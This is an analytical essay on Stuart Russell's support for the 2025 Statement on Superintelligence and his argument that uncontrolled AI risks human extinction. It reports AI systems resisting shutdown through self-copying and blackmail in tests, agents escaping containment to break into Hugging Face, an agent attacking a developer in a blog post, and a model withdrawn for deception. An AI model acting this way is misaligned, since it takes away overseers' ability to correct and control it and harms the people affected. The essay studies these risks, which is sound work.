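# Stuart Russell's endorsement of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

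## What the statement says and what Russell signed

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence open letter titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is a broad consensus among scientists that "it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the statement at its launch. He has since defended it, while denying that it is a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

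Russell wrote the standard textbook on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities teach from it, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, his interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. His later work is about keeping AI under human control, the subject of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which he founded at Berkeley. He is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to Whitworth's December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*.

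The statement Russell signed calls for a conditional prohibition with no end date, whereas a moratorium runs for a fixed or provisional period. The prohibition would stay in force until both conditions hold, and permanently if either never does. The institute named no authority to impose it and no way to measure scientific agreement or public support.

The statement's verb matters, whether or not the choice was deliberate. Before the prohibition is lifted, scientists have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. A researcher could believe that safe superintelligence is possible and still doubt that the companies now racing to build it would make it safe. Russell holds this view. He told Whitworth that he thinks it can be done, along a long and narrow technical path that nobody is currently following. In March 2026 a coalition repeated the clause almost word for word in its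 Pro-Human AI Declaration, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, but the declaration requires scientists to agree only that it *can* be done safely. Russell's present opinion would therefore count towards lifting a prohibition under the declaration, but against lifting it under the statement he signed.

### The preamble and its definitions

The institute's short preamble above the sentence begins with the benefits AI tools may bring to health and prosperity, then turns to the companies that aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists worries ranging from people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, through the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to threats to national security and human extinction. A signatory need share only one of these worries. Someone who expects mass unemployment but thinks extinction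 far-fetched can sign in good conscience alongside Russell, whose own case rests mainly on extinction. This helps explain how such a mixed group came to agree, and it also means that the number of signatures is poor evidence for any particular worry.

According to the end of its preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People who privately dislike the race may keep quiet because each supposes that few others agree, and a public list of names removes that reason. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, defends the text on these grounds, as an expression of shared opinion that did not need a worked-out policy behind it.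 By that standard, the lack of an enforcement clause is not a serious fault. Russell has set himself a harder task by describing the sentence as a proposal to require safety measures, because a proposal has to be workable.

The institute also published two definitions of the superintelligence it wants prohibited. The preamble has the strict one given above. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". (The institute's website now dates the release 27 March 2026, five months after the launch it announces.) Requiring "most" tasks rather than "essentially all" covers far more systems, and the release also drops the word "significantly". A system that narrowly beats every human at three quarters of cognitive tasks and is mediocre at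 the rest would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the preamble's. A prohibition based on the looser definition would therefore take effect earlier, perhaps by years. The signatories endorsed the strict definition, but newspaper readers mostly saw something like the looser one, for instance in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025).

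Russell often uses a third term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), where the statement has "superintelligence". He means a system that at least equals humans in every dimension of ability. News reports of the launch, such as SpaceDaily's, define AGI as matching all human intellectual abilities and superintelligence as exceeding them. In the German text of his newspaper interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell sums up the letter as saying that AGI may come only once it is clear how to make it safe. Taken literally, his summary lowers the threshold from systems that outperform all humans to systems that match them.

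How much this matters depends on how far apart AGI and superintelligence are. One signatory, commenting under Mowshowitz's article, wanted the statement to prohibit AGI outright, arguing that nobody can identify research that leads to AGI and certainly no further, since anyone with a human-level system can add hardware to make it think faster or run many copies in parallel. If that is right, Russell's looseness about the distinction matters little, because a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to stop work short of AGI anyway. If the gap turns out to be wide, he has been asking in interviews for more than he signed. Another reader replied that too few people yet agree on stopping AGI for a statement about it to be useful, but this doesn't address whether research could safely stop at AGI.

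### Who signed, and who did not

In the statement's first days, Russell's name was third on its front page, after Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning. Hardin also lists less predictable names, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the next newsletter from the organisers at the Future of Life Institute, also reports signatures from eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and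 Meta.

The heads of the best-known AI companies did not sign, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also trying to build AGI. Asked about this, Russell told Whitworth: "The investors are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts about this." He said of Musk only that "he's in the race", and added that the two had not spoken for years.

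This explanation has some support. Altman and Amodei had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, when signing committed them to nothing, and Musk had signed a call for a pause that same year. Researchers at the same companies, who do not have to raise the money, did sign in 2025. But Russell was inferring a motive, and a chief executive may also have thought the statement wrong, or too vague to associate with a company. In July 2026 Amodei signed another statement, "Pacing the Frontier", together with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Investors evidently tolerated this, which complicates Russell's explanation, although the request fell well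 short of a prohibition on the product the companies are trying to make.

Published counts of the signatures differ, partly because the number rose quickly. On the day of the launch, The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* repeated the American broadcaster CNBC's figure of more than 800, while Nolan reported more than 1,000. By 6:10 that evening the institute was announcing over 15,000. Soon afterwards its newsletter gave almost 65,000 in the text and "over 65,000" in the headline. The latest figure on the statement's website is 71,390, as of 26 July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition.

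The Future of Life Institute's main website, however, already showed 134,015 signatures on 12 February 2026 and showed the same number on 17 June. A running total would not fall from 134,015 to 71,390 unless someone deleted about half the signatures, so either the two sites are counting different things or one of them is wrong. The lower figure looks safer because it is more recent and comes with some account of what it includes. The entry with the higher figure also dates the launch to 22 September 2025, a month too early.

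### Russell's earlier signatures

Russell had signed at least three public appeals about advanced AI in the two and a half years before the 2025 statement. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* names Russell among the first 1,100 or so signatories, and the letter cites his *Human Compatible* among its sources.

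Even then, in remarks that Sharma (2025) published for the World Economic Forum, Russell complained that some readers mistook the letter for a ban on AI research. He said that companies had built a powerful technology before anyone had written the rules for it, and that a pause would let regulation catch up. No pause followed, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines but had not affected the industry's pace.

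The second appeal was shorter and much milder. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) singles out him and Norvig as the textbook's authors. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement called for no particular action, which made it easy for them to sign. Its preamble also gave creating common knowledge as an aim, so the 2025 statement adopted both its brevity and its stated purpose.

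The third came a month before the statement. On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the agreement. Its examples included handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and releasing uncontrolled software agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, though the campaign did not commit to a particular list. Russell signed, and his Berkeley centre was one of three co-organisers, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

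In principle, a company could build a superintelligence and still respect every red line, as long as the system never crossed one. Russell drew a stricter conclusion at the press briefing, where, according to The Verge Today, he said that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He seems to mean that a developer who cannot predict what a system will do cannot promise that it will respect the red lines, and so should not build it. This position is very close to the October statement, which came a month later and concerns superintelligence rather than AGI.

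Supporters of the October statement disagree about whether it is stronger than the pause letter. Mowshowitz places it between the two appeals of 2023, as more prescriptive than the sentence about extinction but well short of a demand to stop now. A fellow signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. They are judging strength by different measures. The pause letter was broader, since it would have immediately halted every training run above GPT-4, whereas the 2025 statement does not restrict systems that are not on the way to superintelligence. But the pause could have expired after six months, leaving training free to resume with no safety protocols written, while the prohibition proposed in 2025 would not lapse with time.

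The second condition is also new. The pause letter objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, but it gave the public no say over when training could restart, and the other two appeals proposed nothing similar. Under the statement Russell signed in October 2025, the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists had agreed would be safe.

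## Russell's argument from the risk of extinction

Russell wants superintelligence prohibited for now because he thinks that a system built with present methods could kill everyone. He has made this case in interviews, conference talks and pre-trial testimony. The wording and some of the numbers change, but it comes down to five premises:

1. More intelligent entities hold power over less intelligent ones.
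2. Companies are trying to build entities more intelligent than humans.
3. Nobody knows how to keep power over such entities.
4. The people building them put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 25 per cent, and some put it higher.
5. Society would not allow any other technology at anything like that risk.

He concludes that companies should not build such entities until they can show that the risk is far lower. Premises 1 to 3 explain how extinction could happen. A reader who doubts that explanation but trusts the developers' estimates could still reach the conclusion from premises 4 and 5.

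### Gorillas and intelligence

Russell supports premise 1 with what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas have had no say in their own survival since humans, a much more intelligent species, appeared, according to Summify's summary of his interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. People rarely mean gorillas harm, but they clear forests for their own purposes, and the gorillas cannot stop them. Russell argues that humans would be in the same position if they built something much more intelligent than themselves.

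Russell has responded to the objection that intelligence does not guarantee power, since clever people often take orders from less clever ones and software has no body. At a Munich conference in January 2026, which Koch describes in *Germansplaining*, he said that dictators "achieved power through speech" and that AI systems already talk directly to billions of people. He also raised the possibility of a system reaching weapons through a cyberattack. These points explain how software could gain power without a body, but dictators also needed soldiers and officials who would obey them, and it is less clear that a machine could recruit those.

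The biggest weakness in the comparison is that people build AI systems and can try to choose what the systems are for, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Russell answers this with his argument about King Midas, discussed below.

Premise 2 is the least contested, since the companies announce the aim themselves. As further evidence, Russell told Whitworth that forecasts put investment in AI at £3 trillion by 2028, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $26 billion in today's money. The companies may not succeed, and in late 2025 Russell doubted that chatbots would lead to AGI. He nevertheless expects someone to build it eventually, even if the present investment collapses.

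### King Midas and the standard model

Russell thinks his own field made King Midas's mistake when it defined its goal. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. The machine gives no weight to anything left out of the objective, so it will sacrifice any amount of it to achieve the objective slightly better. His Munich example was a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which might give the whole population tumours so that it could run many more trials at once.

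The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. Suppose a machine picks whichever action scores highest on its objective *U*, while people care about something different, *V*. *U* and *V* may agree so closely on everyday actions that tests reveal no problem. A more capable machine can consider many more actions, including ones nobody thought of when writing *U*, so it is more likely to find one that scores very well on *U* and disastrously on *V*. Whatever its objective, it will also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue that objective once it is off. So choosing the machine's objective does not save people from the gorillas' position unless they can state what they want perfectly.

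Russell admitted in Munich that he had missed this problem in the 1994 edition of his textbook. According to Poddtoppen's *The likelihood and risks of superintelligent machines*, a summary of an earlier interview, he now wants the field to start again with machines that are uncertain about what humans want. His formal version of that idea, the assistance game, is relevant to what he would accept as proof of safety.

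Today's chatbots do not fit the Midas argument well. A chatbot asked to cure cancer will understand that it must not give people tumours, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who take that for granted. As evidence that understanding does not guarantee good conduct, Russell cited transcripts in which a chatbot recognised that a child was suicidal and offered to keep the child company during the act when it should have suggested a therapist. That is a dreadful failure of training, but it does not look much like the relentless pursuit of a goal.

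The argument fits the newer reasoning models better. Developers train these partly with "verified rewards", which the model earns by producing answers that can be checked. According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said in a July 2026 podcast that such models pursue an objective relentlessly and do whatever is necessary to reach it. The industry has thus added much of the standard model to systems that began as imitators of human text.

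### Opaque models with borrowed motives

Russell also supports premise 3 by pointing out that developers "grow" a modern AI model rather than design it as an engineer designs a bridge. They automatically adjust a vast number of internal values until the model produces the output they want. Russell compares the later training to telling a dog that it has been good or bad. He calls it the industry's "dirty secret" that the companies and researchers behind these systems "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work". "Faintest" is an exaggeration, since researchers can trace some of what goes on inside a model. But they cannot yet inspect a model and guarantee how it will behave in a new situation, which is enough to support premise 3.

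Training AI systems to imitate people adds a second source of danger. People wrote the training data, and people want to stay alive. At a summit in New Delhi in November 2026, Russell said that AI systems could therefore learn self-preservation from the data and take "pre-emptive" action against humans, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026). Such a system might resist being switched off even if it had no task to finish, whereas a machine of the standard model resists because being switched off would interrupt its task.

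Russell has some experimental evidence. Koch reports him saying that systems given a reason to behave badly in tests invariably do so, and that to avoid being switched off they try to copy themselves, blackmail managers, kill humans or even launch nuclear strikes. In his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he called this kind of evidence "qualitative". That word is more accurate than "invariably", which claims too much. Testers build these scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results establish that models are capable of it but give little indication of how often it would happen elsewhere.

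In the July podcast, Russell addressed whether researchers will solve the control problem in time by distinguishing two moments. One is the "loss-of-control transition", when an AI system becomes capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever humans want. The other comes earlier and is much harder to notice. It is the point when the time left until the transition becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control such a system. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think this earlier point has already passed. That is only their opinion, since nobody can measure either length of time, but it is worrying if they are the ones doing the work.

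### What the developers' estimates are worth

Whitworth's interview gives Dario Amodei's estimate as 25 per cent, Elon Musk's as 20 per cent and that of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as 10 per cent. Russell told a German newspaper in January 2026 that Emmett Shear, briefly the head of OpenAI, puts the risk somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to Chua (2026), in *Is AI getting out of control?*

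Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026) takes its title from a game in which the player has a one-in-six chance of dying (about 17 per cent). Pichai's figure is somewhat lower, and Musk's and Amodei's are higher. The comparison is also too favourable to the companies, because a person who plays Russian roulette has chosen to risk their own life.

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Whitworth describes Amodei's number as the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, which could fall well short of extinction. Russell usually presents the estimates as conditional, saying that if a company succeeds in building AGI, there is a 10, 20, 25 or even 50 per cent chance that everyone dies. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, unlike most of the others.

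In December 2025, lawyers asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. He called it "the right question" and admitted that he could not say where the widely quoted figures came from. As far as he knew, the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 per cent, for instance, was a best guess.

Company heads may also have a motive to exaggerate, since saying their product might end the world can attract investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* argues that OpenAI used such scenarios to build its brand. Russell believes the fear is real, and told the podcast that the executives are "really quite terrified" but cannot leave the race. Outsiders have little way to distinguish real fear from exaggeration.

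The testimony was for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk's lawyers called Russell as a witness. OpenAI asked the court to exclude him, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In April 2026 the judge kept extinction out of the trial, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported. But the case was about whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a non-profit, and according to SecurityWeek the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of the technology. Her decision was therefore not a ruling on Russell's estimates. The estimates are still speculative, as Russell had more or less conceded, but he can make his argument with estimates that are far from accurate, as his calculation of acceptable risk shows.

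### How much risk is acceptable

Russell told Whitworth that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell does not show his working in the interview, and dividing 10 per cent by one in 100 million gives ten million, which is larger than his answer. He used the larger figure in Munich a month later, where Koch heard him say that we are off "by a factor of 10m". The figures probably differ because his limit applies to each year, as he specified in his testimony, whereas 10 per cent is usually the chance of extinction ever happening. The following table is a reconstruction that spreads the 10 per cent evenly over different periods.

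| Period over which the 10 per cent is spread | Risk per year | Times over a limit of 1 in 100 million | Times over a limit of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 years | 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |

With the more lenient limit, periods of 10 to 100 years give exactly Russell's range. A period of 100 years with both of his limits gives the same range, and there is no way to tell which calculation he had in mind, if either. Hubinger's estimate, more than 10 per cent within a decade, belongs in the middle row. The Munich figure would be right only if the whole danger fell in a single year, such as the year somebody first switched on a superintelligence. That assumption isn't absurd, but Russell would need to argue for it.

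Russell's limit for the risk of extinction and his basis for it also vary between sources. Koch gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million a year, ten times higher than in Whitworth's interview, but the limit for extinction is one in 100 million in both. In his testimony, Russell derived the limit from asteroids and said that the risk from AI should be comparable to such background risks or lower. Summify lists his figure for natural extinction as one in 500 million to one in a billion, which would make one in 100 million five to ten times the natural risk. In the German interview, he said that the acceptable level was presumably zero.

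Russell asks for a limit on the risk of extinction that is 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, which is, if anything, lenient. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill roughly 800,000 times as many, and a limit scaled to the number of deaths would be about one in eight trillion a year.

These discrepancies matter little when the gap is so large. If the developers have overestimated the danger a thousandfold, 10 per cent becomes one in 10,000, and even spread over a century that is still 100 times his more lenient limit. Premise 5 therefore applies even if the subjective estimates are wildly wrong, but they cannot persuade someone who thinks the true chance is practically nil. Engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and astronomers can count asteroids, but extinction by AI has no comparable record to show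 whether the risk is above or below one in 100 million. Russell responds by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

Nuclear weapons are also an apparent counterexample to premise 5, since governments keep them although they could destroy whole nations. When the German interviewer raised this, Russell accepted that nobody demands zero risk of mass death from weapons, but thought people often overstate the risk of outright extinction. He added that governments work extremely hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while the AI industry tries to spread its technology as fast and as widely as possible. This is a fair point about how governments treat the two technologies, but it does not rebut the objection that states sometimes accept enormous risks when they think they have no choice.

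Others would accept more risk for the sake of the benefits, which might include cures for most diseases. Russell answers that many of these benefits do not need AGI. His example is the specialised protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, which are built for one problem. He also thinks people misjudge the kind of risk involved. He told Whitworth that passengers trust an aeroplane because a system exists for testing it, but superintelligence would be an untested aeroplane that the whole world boards at once and that never lands.

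### The plateau and the bubble

The urgency of this risk depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and at the end of 2025 Russell did not expect it soon. In the December interview he said that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau" with language models, because developers had used up the world's high-quality text. He called the evidence that AI was useful "pretty mixed, even for routine software production". In January 2026 he said that reasoning models were closer to AGI than pure language models, but thought that the field probably still needed new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was a 25 per cent chance that these would come before investors lost patience, and a 75 per cent chance that the investment bubble would burst first.

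Russell's own numbers still leave far too much risk, even though a 75 per cent chance of a crash seems to weaken the case for a quick prohibition. If the chance of AGI before the crash is 25 per cent, and the chance of extinction given AGI is 10 per cent, the combined chance is 2.5 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is 250,000 times his more lenient limit. Russell hoped that a crash would bring "a decade of respite" for redirecting the technology, but he described the 25 per cent case as in some ways the worse one, since AGI would arrive with no solution to the control problem.

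AI kept improving in 2026, contrary to Russell's claim of a plateau. He was right that good text is finite, but verified rewards let a model keep learning from problems with checkable answers, without new human writing. By July 2026 he described reasoning models as having, in principle, "no formal limits". The bubble had not burst by the start of December 2026. He gave no date for that forecast, so it may still come true, but the respite he hoped for has not come. Anyone who accepted his argument in December 2025 now has more reason to hurry, and also some reason to trust his forecasts less.

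### The agent incidents of 2026

In February 2026 Russell told a summit in India that "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control". His example, in NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*, was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. After a developer rejected code the agent had submitted to a software project, it published a blog post accusing the developer of bias and ego, and later removed the post. Russell also mentioned emails he receives from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. The emails are weak evidence, since a person can easily prompt a chatbot to write one.

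The events of the summer were more serious. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to Chua, the outside evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of them were involved, 700 of them directly. By early September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had evaded containment.

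Gardels treats the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI has entered Russell's loss-of-control transition. In the remarks he quotes, Russell does not mention the break-in and places the transition in the future, speaking of what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens". In November he asked who stays in control as agents gain autonomy. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) says that perhaps nobody does, citing agents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

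Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects this way of describing the break-in. In an interview presented in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering that could have prevented the break-in. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look powerful. Techdirt also calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

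Russell can accept much of this, because the Midas argument doesn't require a system to have intentions. It requires only that the system pursue its objective by means its makers failed to rule out. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the break-in similarly, as an agent pursuing a test far beyond what the researchers intended. But Khlaaf's account does weaken premise 3. If ordinary precautions would have contained these agents, the incident is evidence that a company was careless, and ordinary safety regulation might be enough. To justify a prohibition, Russell has to argue that the same precautions would fail against a system more intelligent than the people who set them up, a claim that could not be tested on the agents of 2026.

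## What Russell thinks the two conditions require

In a comment that Hardin published with the launch, Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He told a German newspaper in January 2026 that the signatories had not meant to demand a ban. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", and Whitworth, who interviewed Russell at length, still described it as calling for a ban.

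### A ban or a safety requirement

Russell treats the statement as a conditional prohibition, and the words "not lifted before" support that reading. Such a prohibition works like the law on new medicines, under which a company may not sell a drug until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe. People don't generally call that law a ban on medicine. A permanent ban, such as the one on biological weapons, has no test that a developer could pass. A moratorium ends on a date, or when the people who imposed it think enough time has passed.

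If a government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can act, the product stays on sale while the evidence is inconclusive. Under the statement, inconclusive evidence would stop a company from building its system, because the company has to show first that the system is safe. Russell told the German newspaper that someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding is not a sceptic about nuclear power, and he sees his own work on AI in the same way.

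Russell is right that the proposal is not a ban in form, but it would act as one at first. He says nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so no company could meet the first condition now. A company with a superintelligence project would have to close it at once and might wait decades to reopen it.

Russell does not want to stop AI in general. When an interviewer asked whether he would press a button to stop all AI progress, he answered "Not yet". His answer is consistent with the statement, which does not restrict most AI research, though "yet" suggests he could change his mind.

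Russell's dispute with Dario Amodei in September 2026 shows why he dislikes the word "moratorium". Amodei had proposed slowing the most advanced AI development, as a safety car in Formula 1 slows every driver without stopping the race. Russell replied that safety requirements cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article. A new aircraft enters service only once it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He noted some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models reaching a given level of capability should need safety certificates.

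The comparison with aircraft supports a weaker rule than the one Russell signed. Boeing needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, but it builds and flies prototypes long before that. The statement would prohibit development itself. This difference could matter a great deal for superintelligence, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a far more capable system might cause harm during testing. Russell's other comparison, to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands, fits the statement better because it allows no test flight.

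### What would count as proof of safety

Russell told Whitworth that people should not board that aeroplane "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". In the German interview he said that companies must prove, to the scientific community's satisfaction, that their systems are safe and benefit people. He then admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI. It is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to. A general AI system has countless uses and can do harm in as many ways, and nobody can list them all.

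He therefore proposes behavioural red lines, meaning specific acts that a system must never perform. His examples are copying itself without human permission, pretending to be human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector can check for such acts, unlike a general requirement that a system be "safe".

In the same interview Russell said that rules are effective only if obeying them necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. His three examples do not meet that standard, because a system could respect all of them and still crash the financial markets or help a government crush its opponents. Red lines are more useful as a preliminary test, since a developer that cannot show that its system will never copy itself certainly cannot show that the system will never cause a catastrophe. Failing the test would be good grounds for keeping the prohibition, but passing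 it would not be enough to lift it.

The permitted risk is also too small to verify in practice by testing alone. In September Russell again put the limit for losing control at about one in 100 million a year. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, *n* trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so testing would need about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. Verifying the limit would instead require a mathematical proof that the system's design keeps it under control, and good evidence that the real machine fits the mathematics.

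### Assistance games

Russell's own attempt at such a design is the assistance game, a formal model of a machine that serves a person's goals without being certain what they are. The uncertainty is his answer to the King Midas problem. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains, nobody can write down every goal, exception and caveat with the right weights. The machine therefore has to keep learning what people want.

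Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that its owner will be glad, which is worth +10, and a probability of 0.4 that the owner wanted to keep them, which is worth −10. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can throw the papers out, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
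- It can announce its plan and let the owner either allow it or switch the robot off. An owner who knows what is in the box will stop the robot only when the plan is bad, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner, even though it expects the plan to be good. It has no motive to disable its off switch, because an owner who reaches for the switch gives it new information. Russell told Whitworth that he has been working on "AI systems that are happy to be turned off", in the sense that they have no motive to resist. A robot certain that the plan was good would expect 10 whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing from asking.

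The result depends on the owner's judgement. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that the plan is good, and let *e* be the probability that the owner makes the wrong decision. Acting alone is worth 20*p* − 10, and asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is better only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot, which means *e* is less than 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.6, the robot will ask as long as the owner is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, but if *p* is 0.99, it will ask only if the owner is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

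That can do harm when the robot is overconfident. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the owner is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from asking, so it throws the papers out. On average the owner gets 2, but would have got 5.5 if the robot had asked. The protection is weakest when a machine is more intelligent than its owner, the case that worries Russell most, because such a machine will often have good reason to trust its own judgement.

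The example also has only one owner, whereas a superintelligence would affect billions of people who want incompatible things. And it assumes that the robot's real aim is to benefit its owner. Developers cannot yet confirm that the models they train have this aim, so the mathematics describes a machine worth building but gives no assurance about existing models.

### Whether the scientific condition can be met

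Russell nevertheless thinks that safe superintelligence is possible, and he contrasts himself with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told Whitworth that they "see no way" to make a system both superintelligent and safe. Soares also supported the statement, although he would have worded it differently. The prohibition is in effect a permanent ban for someone who sees no way to meet the first condition, whereas Russell sees it as a reason to change the direction of research. The text suits both of them because it does not specify how likely the condition is to be met.

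In October 2026 Russell seemed to move closer to the pessimists. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that he said we cannot build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want. He had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted using it. He also thought it was a mistake to see alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

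In these remarks, Russell was rejecting one route to safety, the one that requires a complete and correct account of human wishes. He has argued against it for years. In assistance games, the machine does not know exactly what people want. The robot with the box of papers asks because it is imperfectly aligned by design. An imperfectly aligned machine might still be safe and controllable, as the statement requires, if people could always correct it. Russell's remarks therefore do not necessarily make the first condition impossible to meet.

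Russell's own strictest remarks are a bigger threat to the condition. He has said that the aeroplane must "work perfectly for ever" and that the acceptable risk of extinction is presumably zero. No engineer can promise either. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But a design could in principle meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million. He should keep to that limit if he wants people to believe that the proposal is not a ban.

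### Public buy-in

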